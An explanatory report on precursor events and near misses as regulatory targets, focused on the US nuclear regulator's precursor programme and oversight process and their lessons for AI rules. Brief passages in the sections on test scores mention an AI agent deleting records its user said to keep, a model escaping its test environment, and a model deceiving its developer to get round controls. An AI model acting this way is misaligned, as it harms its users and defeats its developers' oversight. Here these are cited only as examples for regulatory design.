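# Precursor events and near misses as regulatory targets in place of catastrophic outcomes

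## What is a precursor event, and why would a regulator act on one?

A precursor is an event or condition that would lead to catastrophe if further failures occurred. Nuclear and aviation regulators collect and study reports of precursors, and sometimes act against the companies involved. They do this because the events they most want to prevent, such as a reactor meltdown or the loss of an airliner, are too rare and too destructive to use as an ongoing measure of safety. Lawmakers writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face a harder version of this problem because the catastrophes that most concern them have never happened.

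### The trouble with a count of zero

When a harm is common, a regulator can measure it to see whether the rules are working. At a workshop described in *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), US officials and researchers took smokestack emissions as the easy case, because a monitor in the stack can record them continuously. With rare catastrophes there is nothing to record, so regulators have to predict performance instead. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Transportation Research Board, 2018), written for the US pipeline safety agency, adds that even trends in incident reports may not help a regulator choose rules if catastrophes are the main concern.

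A careful operator and a careless one can each run for thirty years without a disaster, so a clean record is weak evidence that an operator is careful. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch 1995) explains to surgeons a statistical rule of thumb for how high the risk could still be after such a record. Suppose that each trial (an operation, a flight, a year of running a reactor) carries the same risk r of disaster, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no disaster in n trials is then (1 − r)^n. The highest risk that still fits the record, allowing a 5% chance of error, is the r that solves (1 − r)^n = 0.05. For n above 30, this is roughly 3/n, which is why the rule is called the "rule of three".

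Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations. No patient in any of them had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, those records were still compatible with a risk of 4 in 1,000, or even 12 in 100.

The same statistical problem is much worse for a nuclear regulator. To be 95% confident that the chance of core damage (overheating that wrecks the reactor's fuel) is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, it would need about 30,000 reactor-years of operation without a case. A fleet of 100 reactors would take about 300 years to accumulate that much operation, and the reactors would have to stay the same throughout.

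The rule gives an upper limit on an event's frequency, and reading that limit as an estimate is misleading. Drug regulators' guidance applies the rule to side effects that no trial participant suffered, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make some of them look more frequent than they are. A zero count is therefore weak evidence of safety and no evidence of danger.

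### One skid and the words for it

A single driving incident can illustrate most of the field's vocabulary. A driver takes a bend in the rain on worn tyres. The car skids into the opposite lane, misses an oncoming car by a metre, and stops on the verge, and nobody is hurt.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A state of a system that can lead to harm once other conditions join it | Worn tyres on a wet road |
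| Precursor | An event or condition that forms part of a sequence that would end in catastrophe if further failures occurred | The skid |
| Barrier | Any safeguard, technical or human, that must fail before the sequence reaches catastrophe | Anti-lock brakes, the driver's steering, seat belts |
| Near miss | A precursor that caused no harm because a late safeguard worked or by chance | The car slides past the other car and stops |
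| Low-severity failure | A failure that did occur and may have caused some harm, but far less than a catastrophe | The two cars scrape mirrors instead |
| Accident | An unplanned event that causes harm, small or great | Any collision; a fatal head-on crash would be the catastrophe |
| Leading indicator | A measurement meant to warn of future harm | Skids per million kilometres |
| Lagging indicator | A count of harm already done | Road deaths per year |

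Writers define several of these words differently. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), which reports on a US project comparing practice across industries, uses a deliberately broad definition of precursors. It includes all the conditions, events and sequences that lead up to accidents, even earthquakes and hurricanes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the word only for events above a set level of severity.

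If the reporting threshold is too high, companies will not report dangerous events that nobody foresaw, but if it is too low, false alarms will overwhelm the system and staff will stop taking it seriously. The academy's committee also warned that a precise definition may be impossible for a technology that is new or immature, or that has not yet had a quantitative risk analysis; both conditions apply to much of AI.

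The glossary of *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies an engineering method of hazard analysis to advanced AI, avoids the word "accident" because it seems to exclude deliberate misuse. "Incident" is a worse term because its definitions differ, so two tallies of "AI incidents" may include different kinds of events. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use it for near misses as well as for harm. The definitions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU AI Act require harm, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

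The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes a near miss as an almost complete progression towards an accident, in which one more event would have produced it. According to the nuclear safety consultant Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, the accident doesn't happen either because some aggravating factor was absent or because some protection worked. When a driver runs a red light at a busy junction and hits nobody, the absent factor is another car. In the mid-1990s, a steam pipe broke at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut and injured no one because the workers happened to be at lunch.

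It matters a good deal why an accident was avoided. A skidding driver may miss another car by steering clear, in which case a safeguard worked and may work again, or only because the other car happened to be a metre further on. Both cases may be logged as the same near miss. This creates the ambiguity that the academy's committee saw in every precursor, which is evidence of risk because something went wrong and evidence of safety because the disaster did not follow.

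Insulating foam had come loose and struck the space shuttle on 65 of the 79 missions with usable photographs. NASA managers found this record reassuring and came to treat the strikes as routine. In 2003, a foam strike on the wing destroyed *Columbia*.

### What a regulator gains by acting early

The most obvious advantage of precursors is that there are many of them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Precursors are also often easier to investigate, because the machinery is usually intact, the witnesses are alive, and people talk more freely when they are not facing a claim for damages.

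Precursor events can also give warning in time to prevent an accident. About eighteen months before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and operators misread the signals for a while before they halted the sequence. According to the National Academy of Engineering, Davis-Besse's managers documented the event and learned from it but told nobody outside the plant. At Three Mile Island, a valve also stuck open and operators also misread the signals, and part of the core melted. A regulator that collects reports of such events can warn other plants.

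With one more number, precursors can also stand in for the missing catastrophe rate. That number is the conditional probability of catastrophe: the chance that a given precursor would have gone on to become one. The expected rate of catastrophe is the frequency of the precursor multiplied by this probability, added up over all the kinds of precursor that matter. (The nuclear version is the conditional core damage probability, or CCDP, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates from models of each plant.)

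Suppose a delivery company's vans skid 200 times a year and one skid in 10,000 kills someone. The company should expect 0.02 deaths a year, or one every fifty years. If better tyres halve the number of skids, its managers will see the drop in skids within a year, but it would take generations to see a drop in deaths.

But halving the skids halves the deaths only if the death rate stays at one in 10,000 skids. Suppose the company's new policy eliminates slow skids in car parks but not fast ones on wet bends. The number of skids falls by half, but the danger hardly changes. Much of the argument over precursors is about whether anyone knows how often they lead to disaster, and whether that rate stays the same as people work to reduce the number of precursors.

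### Three ways to write a safety rule

A regulator that wants fewer deaths from those vans can write the rule in three ways. It can prescribe the means, such as fitting new tyres when the tread wears down to three millimetres. It can require a management process, in which the company studies its fleet's risks, writes a plan to reduce them, carries it out and reviews it every year. Or it can set a performance standard, which specifies a result and lets the company choose the method.

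Prescribed means are easy to inspect. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* observes that they also leave little room for better methods and are far removed from the harm that prompted the rule. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* describes management rules as directing firms to plan towards public goals. These rules are useful where nobody can measure the outcome directly, but the agency needs enough expertise to tell a serious plan from one that exists only on paper. Officials often wrongly call these rules "performance-based", even though a company can comply without achieving any particular result.

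The textbook performance standard is an emissions limit, which the legal scholar Cary Coglianese uses as his example in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017). A factory must keep its pollution below a set level but may choose how, so it can find the cheapest way. This works only if someone can measure the pollution.

A rule that prohibits meltdowns is a performance standard of a sort, and so is a law that makes a company pay for the disasters it causes. Neither gives the regulator anything to check until a disaster has happened. The National Academies doubt that the threat of paying later is enough by itself. Firms may believe the disaster will never happen, and bankruptcy limits what they can lose.

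One solution is to keep the performance standard but apply it to an earlier event. A limit on skids per million kilometres still requires a result and leaves the method open, but the result is a substitute for the one that matters. Regulators often do this. Coglianese and colleagues contrast a rule against injuries from air crashes with a rule that aircraft must have enough engine power to climb quickly to cruising altitude. Both rules require results, but only the first directly concerns safety. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese 2017) treats the distance between the required outcome and the regulator's goal as one of the main ways in which performance standards differ, and a precursor measure is a performance standard with some distance between the two.

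The gap between a substitute target and the regulator's goal can cause harm. To reduce child poisonings, US regulators once required containers for medicines and hazardous household products to pass a test of child resistance. Companies met the standard, but adults also found the containers hard to open. Many therefore left aspirin bottles open, which made poisoning more likely. It took years for a revised standard to require that adults could open the containers too.

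### Events and test scores

Precursor regulation deals with events that happen in operation or during testing, such as a backup pump failing when an engineer starts it, or an AI agent deleting records that its user told it to keep. A score on a capability test is not a precursor. It measures how well a system performs on a chosen set of tasks, such as the share of hacking exercises that an AI model completes. No sequence has begun and no barrier has held or given way, so there is no conditional probability to estimate. A high score may still be a good reason to put barriers around a model.

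The line between a test result and an event blurs a little, because tests can produce events. If a model breaks out of the closed environment where its developers are testing it, the break-out is an event, whatever the model scored. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, draws a similar line. It counts a model's deception of its developer to get round controls as a "critical safety incident" only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

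*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that benchmark scores and pre-release evaluations cannot give enough assurance on their own, and that near misses should count as data about the whole working system, including its people and procedures. Such data is scarce for now. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, though mature high-risk industries have such systems.

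### Four levels of legal weight

Once a regulator has settled on a precursor, the law can attach more or less to it. Four levels are worth keeping apart.

1. A duty to report. The company must tell the authority that the event happened. US nuclear operators must report departures from the basis of their licence and failures of safety functions, and Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, credits this existing duty with making the commission's precursor programme possible.
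2. A trigger for closer oversight. The event brings more inspections, or moves the company into a stricter tier of rules.
3. An enforceable limit. Too many events, or one that is bad enough, is itself a violation, and the company faces a penalty even if nobody came to harm.
4. Evidence in a lawsuit. After an accident, the injured party uses earlier precursors to show that the company knew of the danger and did nothing.

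A precursor must meet a different standard at each of these levels. A reporting duty is worthwhile if people can learn from the events. A trigger for inspection can be useful despite false alarms, since the inspection should expose them. An enforceable limit punishes a company for an event that may have hurt no one, so it is hard to defend unless fewer such events mean fewer catastrophes.

Lawsuits, by contrast, come after the harm has occurred, and the argument is about what the company knew. They can also discourage companies from recording precursors, because US courts often let the other side obtain precursor reports written before an accident. The National Academy of Engineering found that some organisations were reluctant to set up formal reporting for this reason, and some relied on word of mouth.

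The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, which closes their 2018 study of high-hazard industries, takes a position between the second level and the third. It encourages regulators to work with industry on tracking near misses and other precursors, to monitor the effects of their own rules, and to help companies assess themselves. It also cautions that precursor data may not correlate closely enough with major incidents to support enforceable limits.

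That caution raises an empirical question and a legal one. The empirical question is whether a company or industry with fewer precursors is less likely to have a catastrophe. The legal question is whether the law can rest on precursors, and at which of the four levels. Evidence that precursors predict catastrophes would not settle the legal question, because a count that predicts well when nobody has a reason to keep it down may predict badly once somebody does.

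## How does the US nuclear regulator calculate how close an event came to core damage?

Since 1979, analysts in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) Accident Sequence Precursor Program have calculated a conditional core damage probability (CCDP) for each near miss at a nuclear plant. The CCDP is the chance that the event would have ended in core damage. The accuracy of any risk estimate based on precursors depends on the accuracy of this calculation.

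### Three Mile Island and the first study

The method goes back to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the risk of a reactor accident by listing chains of failures and calculating the probability of each. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the programme to a review of that study by the Lewis Committee, which recommended in 1978 that the commission use the same method to analyse real precursors as they occurred. The NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island that March. In January 1980 the report of an official inquiry into the accident concluded that both the industry and the NRC had to evaluate operating experience systematically.

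Sattison, who helped to build the programme's later risk models, thinks it unfortunate that the work began just after the Three Mile Island accident. Everyone then wanted to know how close other plants had come to the same accident, so analysts concentrated on scoring individual past events. They paid less attention to identifying the most common kinds of failure, which would have shown where plants were weak.

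For the first study, published in June 1982, analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, identified 169 precursors and estimated the frequency of severe core damage at 2.3 × 10^-3 per reactor-year. In a fleet of 100 reactors, that would mean an accident about every four years. The 58 precursors of 1980 and 1981 were no rarer, but most were less dangerous, and the estimate fell more than tenfold, to 1.6 × 10^-4.

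### From an event report to a probability

The process starts with licensee event reports, which US operators are already required to file. Reviewers at the Idaho National Laboratory check each report against a list of criteria. They keep reports of shutdowns with complications, failures of safety systems, and events that could start an accident, such as a coolant leak or the loss of power from the grid. They also keep reports of anything else that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. They screen out about 85% of reports.

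An NRC analyst then looks for a quick reason to drop each remaining event, such as evidence that the damaged equipment could still have done its job, or a deliberately pessimistic calculation showing that the risk was tiny. If inspectors have already scored a problem under the NRC's colour-coded system of findings, the analyst can often use their result.

Any other event needs a detailed analysis, which the analyst does with a computer model of the particular plant. The model combines event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from something that disturbs the reactor and splits at each barrier into a branch where the barrier works and a branch where it fails. Each path ends with either a safe reactor or core damage. Fault trees supply the probabilities at the splits. A fault tree for "emergency power fails" breaks that failure down into combinations of smaller ones, such as one generator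 being under repair while the other fails to start.

Full models are very large. The model of Leibstadt, a Swiss plant, has 309 event trees and 4,260 fault trees, according to *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018).

The analyst changes the model to match the event. Whatever failed gets a failure probability of 1. Barriers that worked or weren't needed keep their ordinary failure probabilities, because they might have failed. The analyst also estimates whether the crew could have repaired the equipment or found another way to do its job. A second analyst checks the work. If the event qualifies as a precursor, the plant's operator has 30 days to comment before the NRC publishes the result.

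A simplified example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a storm cuts a plant off from the grid and the reactor shuts down. The fuel still gives off heat, so the plant must keep supplying the reactor with cooling water. Three barriers remain:

- The emergency diesel generators fail with probability 0.02.
- If they fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam fails with probability 0.05.
- If the pump fails too, the operators fail to restore power in time with probability 0.01.

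If these failures are independent, the CCDP is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 10^-5, or 1 in 100,000.

But suppose the pump's controls run on batteries that the generators recharge. If losing the generators raises the pump's failure probability to 0.5, the CCDP is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 10^-4. This is ten times higher than before, even though each machine is just as reliable as before when the others are working. If the generators had failed during the storm, the analyst would replace 0.02 with 1, making the CCDP another 50 times higher.

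| Event | Generators | Pump | Operators | CCDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid lost, failures independent | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 10^-5 |
| Grid lost, pump depends on generators | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 10^-4 |
| Grid lost and generators failed, failures independent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 × 10^-4 |
| Grid lost and generators failed, pump depends on them | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 5 × 10^-3 |

Often, equipment fails without disturbing the reactor, as when a generator does not start during a test. The analyst then calculates the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) over the time the equipment was out of action. This is roughly the extra yearly risk multiplied by that time in years. If a plant's yearly probability of core damage is 2 × 10^-5 with the generator and 6 × 10^-5 without it, three months without it add 4 × 10^-5 × 0.25 = 10^-5. When a reactor shuts down unexpectedly while equipment is out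 of action, the NRC calculates both ΔCDP and the probability of core damage given the shutdown, and records the higher one.

Analysts also look for overlapping outages. Suppose an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and engineers work out that it had been unable to run since the previous test. If the plant's other generator was out for maintenance for five days that month, the plant had no working emergency generator on those days. The risk over those five days may exceed the risk over the rest of the month.

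### Which events count as precursors

An event is a precursor if its conditional core damage probability (CCDP) or increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) is at least 10^-6, or one in a million. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at 10^-4 because, according to its *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, a single event at that level generally carries more risk than most plants' own assessments predict for a whole year. The NRC calls a precursor "significant" at 10^-3 and includes it in its reports to Congress.

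For events that disturb the reactor, the threshold can be higher than 10^-6. The NRC calculates the CCDP for a plant that permanently loses its feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor, and its condenser, which turns the steam back into water, while all its safety equipment still works. If the result is above 10^-6, it becomes the plant's threshold for these events. This is meant to keep routine shutdowns out of the count.

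A fire at Waterford, a plant in Louisiana, shows the effect of this rule. On 21 March 2024 a main transformer failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire badly damaged a second transformer, so part of the plant's safety equipment lost its outside power and a diesel generator took over. The fire brigade took 41 minutes to put the fire out, while operators had to cut back the flow of feedwater by hand. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the CCDP was 6 × 10^-6, six times the general threshold. But Waterford's own threshold is 1.8 × 10^-5, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

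Four months later the first reactor at South Texas lost grid power. The event's CCDP was only 4 × 10^-6, but it was a precursor because South Texas has a lower threshold. The threshold is highest at the plants where the standard loss of cooling is most dangerous, so the number of precursors is not a count of all events above a single level of risk.

### Ten precursors in 2024

The NRC's analysts reviewed 165 event reports from 2024. Screening removed 141, and eight of the remaining 24 yielded nine precursors, because one report concerned both reactors at the Susquehanna plant and the NRC counts each reactor separately. The tenth precursor, the failure of a diesel generator during a test at Waterford, had no event report.

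Four of the five precursors that the NRC listed in 2023 had no event report. Sattison describes compliance with the reporting duty as "virtually absolute", but operators do not usually have to report the failure of one of several parallel safety systems. The NRC depends on its inspectors to find many of these cases.

There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of these two carried as much risk as about 67 of the others. A regulator could therefore eliminate most precursors but remove only a small part of the risk.

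The NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on 16 June 2026. In a notice the same day, the NRC (2026) stated that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal year 2025 met its criteria for "abnormal occurrences", which it must report to Congress. Those criteria cover significant precursors, so there were none that fiscal year.

NRC staff test the yearly figures for trends. They accept a trend if the p-value, the probability of a pattern at least that strong arising by chance if the underlying rate had stayed the same, is 0.05 or less. For 2015 to 2024, the p-value was 0.6 for all precursors, 0.6 for important ones and 0.7 for an index of their total risk. Of the nine groups of precursors the staff tested, only those at boiling-water reactors, one of the two US reactor types, showed a decline. Its p-value was exactly 0.05, and one borderline result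 in nine tests would not be surprising even if no underlying rate had changed.

Because no group shows a significant increase, the NRC concludes that the industry's risk management and its own oversight remain effective. The tests are weak evidence for this. With only two important precursors in ten years, the rate of such events could double without a test detecting it. There were 16 precursors involving failed diesel generators in the three years to 2024, matching the programme's highest three-year total, and the test for that group still found no trend.

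The results also depend on the years chosen. The NRC found a clear decline in precursors overall for 2013 to 2022 (p = 0.0009). Two years later, it found no clear decline. It found an increase in losses of grid power from 2005 to 2014, a decrease from 2013 to 2022 and no trend from 2015 to 2024.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

The latest event on the NRC's list of significant precursors happened in 2002 at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open before the accident at Three Mile Island. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Cracking of Control Rod Drive Mechanism Nozzles* (2005), workers inspecting the nozzles through which the control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel found three that were leaking through cracks, and one came loose while they were repairing it.

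They then found a large cavity in the vessel's steel head. Nuclear Engineering International reported at the time that boric acid from the leaking coolant had eaten through the carbon steel, which was normally 165 mm thick. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held the coolant in.

The plant's managers told the NRC that their own inadequate inspections of the reactor vessel head had let the leak and the corrosion go on for a long time (Wood, McLaughlin and Loehlein, 2002, *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*). Another sign of the problem was that staff had to clean the air coolers in the reactor building nine times in 1999, after several years of not needing to clean them. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the company saw a reddish-brown discolouration and thought that the coolers themselves were corroding. The company later acknowledged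 that staff had recognised each problem but had not seen what the problems meant together.

The corrosion was also dangerous because it could have started an accident in which the plant needed other equipment that was defective. If the lining had burst, coolant would have poured out of the reactor. Emergency pumps would then have had to recirculate water from a sump at the bottom of the building, but debris might have blocked the sump's screen or damaged the pumps.

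NRC staff working on enforcement had scored the three defects separately, at 4 × 10^-4, 3 × 10^-5 and 3 × 10^-6. When the precursor analysts assessed them together, they calculated an added chance of core damage (ΔCDP) of 6 × 10^-3, or about 1 in 170. This is about fourteen times the sum of the separate scores. The analysis covers February 2001 to the shutdown in February 2002 (Baranowsky, 2004, *Transmittal of Preliminary Davis-Besse ASP Analysis for Internal and Licensee Peer Review*), so the figure includes only the last year of the corrosion.

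The NRC presents the case as proof of the programme's worth, saying that it based its response partly on the analysis, including an order to inspect the reactor heads at other plants. But it issued that order in 2003, and the analysts did not circulate even their preliminary result until September 2004, so the result can at most have confirmed the decision.

The regulator could not calculate the risk from the hole, Davis-Besse's worst problem, or count it as a precursor until someone found it. Such long delays are common. Of the 104 precursors from 2005 to 2014 that involved defective equipment or other degraded conditions, 35 had existed for at least ten years, and 15 of those 35 dated from the plant's construction. A low precursor count may therefore mean that a plant is safe or that its defects are still undiscovered.

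### Adding up the near misses

If the CCDPs are right, their sum should approximate the number of core damage accidents to expect. Wheatley and colleagues set out the reasoning. For each sequence i that could damage a core, let C_i be the condition that starts it. Then:

Expected accidents = Σ Pr(C_i) × CCDP_i ≈ the sum of the CCDPs of the precursors that actually occurred.

The first sum covers all possible events, while the second uses only a sample of those that occurred. Dividing the second sum by the number of reactor-years gives an accident frequency. Suppose a fleet has 40 precursors at 10^-4 each and one at 6 × 10^-3 in 1,000 reactor-years. The sum is 0.01, so the estimated frequency is 10^-5 per reactor-year.

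Precursors provide a larger sample than core damage accidents. Wheatley and colleagues count five such accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years at commercial plants worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. From these alone, the frequency of core damage could be anywhere from 10^-4 to 10^-3 per reactor-year. Using US precursors since 1980, they estimate a US frequency of 6 × 10^-5 per reactor-year, with a range of 4 × 10^-5 to 8 × 10^-5. That range allows for chance variation in which precursors occurred, but not for errors in the method used to calculate their conditional core damage probabilities (CCDPs).

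The sum can count the same risk several times. Suppose the plant in the worked example loses grid power 1,000 times, with independent failures. The expected number of accidents is 1,000 × 10^-5 = 0.01. In about 980 cases the generators start, and the analyst scores each at 10^-5, for a total of 0.0098. In about 19 cases the generators fail but the pump works, and at 5 × 10^-4 each these add 0.0095. In about one case the pump also fails but the operators restore power, and that case adds 0.01. The total is about 0.029, nearly three times the expected number of accidents.

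The error arises because the analyst includes the chance of generator failure in the score for every ordinary event, then counts actual generator failures again at a higher score. Scoring every event from the loss of grid power alone would give the right total but ignore what actually went wrong at the plant. Wheatley and colleagues accept that precursors need a stricter definition to avoid double counting. They point out the same problem with Three Mile Island, which the NRC gives a CCDP of 1 even though the valve that stuck open could have closed.

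Other features of the method make the sum too low. The sum leaves out events below the thresholds, such as the Waterford fire. The analysts also count at most one year of any long-standing defect. At Arkansas Nuclear One, the equipment was inadequately protected against floods for 40 years, so the sum leaves out 39 of them. Nobody has shown that the errors in the two directions cancel out.

The NRC also adds up the risk from precursors each year, but it uses the total as an index to look for trends. This use is more modest, because an index can be wrong by a constant factor and still rise and fall with the risk, as long as the method stays the same from year to year.

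### What the models miss

A CCDP can change a great deal as analysts learn more. In 2012, one of the three phases of the outside power supply failed at the Byron plant in Illinois. The automatic protection did not detect the fault, and the safety equipment that was running shut down. Operators took eight minutes to disconnect the faulty supply so that the diesel generators could start. On the day of the event, the NRC first estimated the CCDP at 7 × 10^-6. After a special inspection revealed the electrical problem, the precursor analysts estimated it at 10^-4, about fourteen times as high, which moved the event from an ordinary precursor to an important one.

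The models have also changed. The first models used two generic sets of event trees, one for each US reactor type, and covered only four kinds of starting event. Analysts first used plant-specific fault trees when they assessed the events of 1994. The criteria for selecting events also changed several times. Sattison concludes that nobody should use the programme's reports to work out overall trends in risk.

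This weakens one of Wheatley and colleagues' main findings, that the US core damage frequency fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. There is still evidence of an improvement, because the analysts used the same selection criteria and methods for 1980 and 1981 as for the years before, and their estimate had already fallen more than tenfold by then.

The most basic limit is that nobody can prove a model includes every route to an accident. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of US precursors between 2000 and 2010. Analysts could extend the models after those events exposed the gaps, but they can't do the same for a sequence that nobody has imagined and that has not yet begun.

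In some years analysts could not score most of the events they considered potentially significant. The report for 1990 listed 28 precursors and another 53 events that were impractical to analyse or lacked enough information. By 1997 there were no events in the second category.

The models still cover some hazards only partly. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all of them in December 2017, and analysts began to include high winds in 2020. As of 2024, most models did not cover fires or floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks from other studies. The programme does not cover security failures.

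### Why the NRC keeps the programme

The NRC's reasons for running the programme hold even without an accurate accident rate. Analysts who apply a model to a real event can find errors in it, which matters because other parts of the agency use the same models. Operators receive the analyses and can learn from events at other plants. The commission also uses the results to check whether its oversight is working, and in 1998 it insisted that this work remain independent of its licensing staff.

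The programme also covers events that enforcement misses. Enforcement staff usually assess an operator's failings one at a time, as they did at Davis-Besse, and they have nothing to assess if the operator did nothing wrong, as at Byron. Precursor analysts consider everything that was out of order at the time, whoever was responsible. About half of the precursors from 2015 to 2024 came from their own analyses, and the rest came from inspection findings.

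A generator failure at Sequoyah, a plant in Tennessee, shows the difference. In 2023 the NRC preliminarily blamed the operator. It later found only a minor violation, which was not serious enough to score and which it could not directly connect to the failure. The precursor analysts still calculated increases in core damage probability of 10^-5 for one reactor and 5 × 10^-6 for the other, and the NRC counted two precursors.

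## What legal consequences follow from a precursor at a nuclear plant?

A precursor score carries no penalty of its own. It measures how dangerous an event was, but the legal consequences depend mainly on what the operator did wrong. In 2024, NRC analysts recorded two precursors at the first reactor of the South Texas plant (one with a preliminary score) and one at the second, yet only the second reactor was due for extra inspections in 2025.

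### The duty to report

Operators must report many events to the NRC whether or not anyone was at fault. For events short of an emergency, the regulation 10 CFR 50.72 requires them to notify the NRC within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021). A second regulation, 10 CFR 50.73, requires a written report within 60 days of discovering an event. Precursor analysts screen these written reports, which are called licensee event reports.

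The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut back the required reporting of events with little or no safety significance. In the NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), staff proposed ending six kinds of quick notification, including those for events that could have stopped a safety system from performing its function. They argued that written reports and routine inspections would keep the agency well enough informed. One staff member formally objected that the change would reduce openness and shift work to the resident inspectors, who are stationed at the plants. Precursor analysts would lose little, since they work from the written reports.

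Failing to make a required report is a violation. The Atomic Energy Act allows fines of several hundred thousand dollars per violation per day, but a missed report usually gets the lowest of the NRC's four severity levels and no fine. Deliberate concealment can lead to much heavier penalties and to prosecution.

### How the NRC grades a plant

Most legal consequences of a precursor come through the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC started in April 2000. Critics had found the previous system inconsistent and subjective, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) adds that industry complaints had led Congress to demand more objective criteria and more freedom for operators in meeting them. The process adds performance standards to a system of prescribed means.

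The grades have two sources. The first is a set of performance indicators that operators calculate from their own data. One of these counts unplanned scrams (sudden reactor shutdowns) per 7,000 hours in which the reactor was critical (sustaining a chain reaction). A reactor with two scrams in 8,000 critical hours over the past year scores 2 × 7,000 / 8,000 = 1.75.

The second source is inspection. Inspectors identify a "performance deficiency" when an operator has fallen short of a requirement or standard in a way it could have foreseen and prevented. If the deficiency is more than minor, it becomes a finding, and the NRC grades it by how much it added to the yearly frequency of core damage.

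| Grade | Core damage frequency added by a finding, per year | Unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 10^-6 | Up to 3 |
| White | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | Above 3, up to 6 |
| Yellow | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | Above 6, up to 25 |
| Red | Above 10^-4 | Above 25 |

The white band starts at 10^-6, which is also the general threshold for precursors. A finding rated white or worse for added core damage risk is therefore normally a precursor too. Findings on security, radiation protection and emergency planning follow other criteria. The NRC did not count the Millstone plant's 2024 white finding on security as a precursor because it did not increase the risk of core damage.

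A table called the Action Matrix converts the grades into consequences. A reactor with only green grades stays in the first column and gets the baseline inspections that every plant receives. One or two white grades move it to the second column, where inspectors make an extra visit and check the operator's corrective actions. A yellow grade moves it to the third column and a red grade to the fourth, with more intensive inspection at each step. A reactor in the fifth column must shut down.

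Until 2026, several white grades could together move a reactor to the third column. In *Staff Requirements* (2026), issued on 26 January, the NRC's five commissioners ended that rule. A run of white findings now has no more effect on a reactor's column than one or two, even though a run may indicate a wider problem. The commissioners also decided that a white finding would no longer count in the matrix if the operator had identified the problem itself, although inspectors would still follow it up. This rewards operators for looking for their own defects.

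### From a shutdown to an extra inspection

The second South Texas reactor shut down automatically on 12 May 2024, and two of its three emergency diesel generators started. The operator filed an event report. NRC inspectors issued a white finding, and the precursor analysts used that grade instead of calculating their own score. A single white finding is enough to put a reactor in the second column, and Nuclear Engineering International lists this one among the five there for 2025. The reactor received more inspection but could keep running.

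The first reactor lost grid power that July, and in October the operator found a relief valve that might not have worked. Analysts classified both as precursors based on their own calculations, but there was no finding above green. The reactor was in the top column for 2025.

### Findings and violations

The same lapse can be both a finding, which concerns poor performance, and a violation, which is a breach of a legal requirement. At the Cook plant in Michigan, a diesel generator failed a starting test in May 2024, and the operator did not identify and correct the defective equipment. The NRC issued a green finding along with a "non-cited violation", which goes on the record without a formal notice.

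In more serious cases, the NRC assesses the significance of the finding and considers enforcement in parallel. After another diesel generator failed in 2023, it wrote to the operator that it had assessed the finding's significance and was considering "escalated enforcement" for the apparent violation. It had not yet issued a notice of violation because neither decision was final. A graded violation usually leads to a formal notice and more inspection. The NRC generally reserves fines for violations that caused actual harm, were deliberate or obstructed its work. After the corrosion at Davis-Besse, it fined the operator $5.45 million for the way the plant had been run and for supplying inaccurate information.

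The Sequoyah case involved a failure for which nobody could be blamed. On 19 September 2023, workers began a 24-hour test of a diesel generator. Hunter (2025) reports in *Failure of Emergency Diesel Generator ‘1B’ During Testing* that alarms sounded after about four and a half hours and operators shut the machine down. An exhaust valve had fallen into a cylinder and damaged its wall, and the engine had lost cooling water. Repairs took until 29 September.

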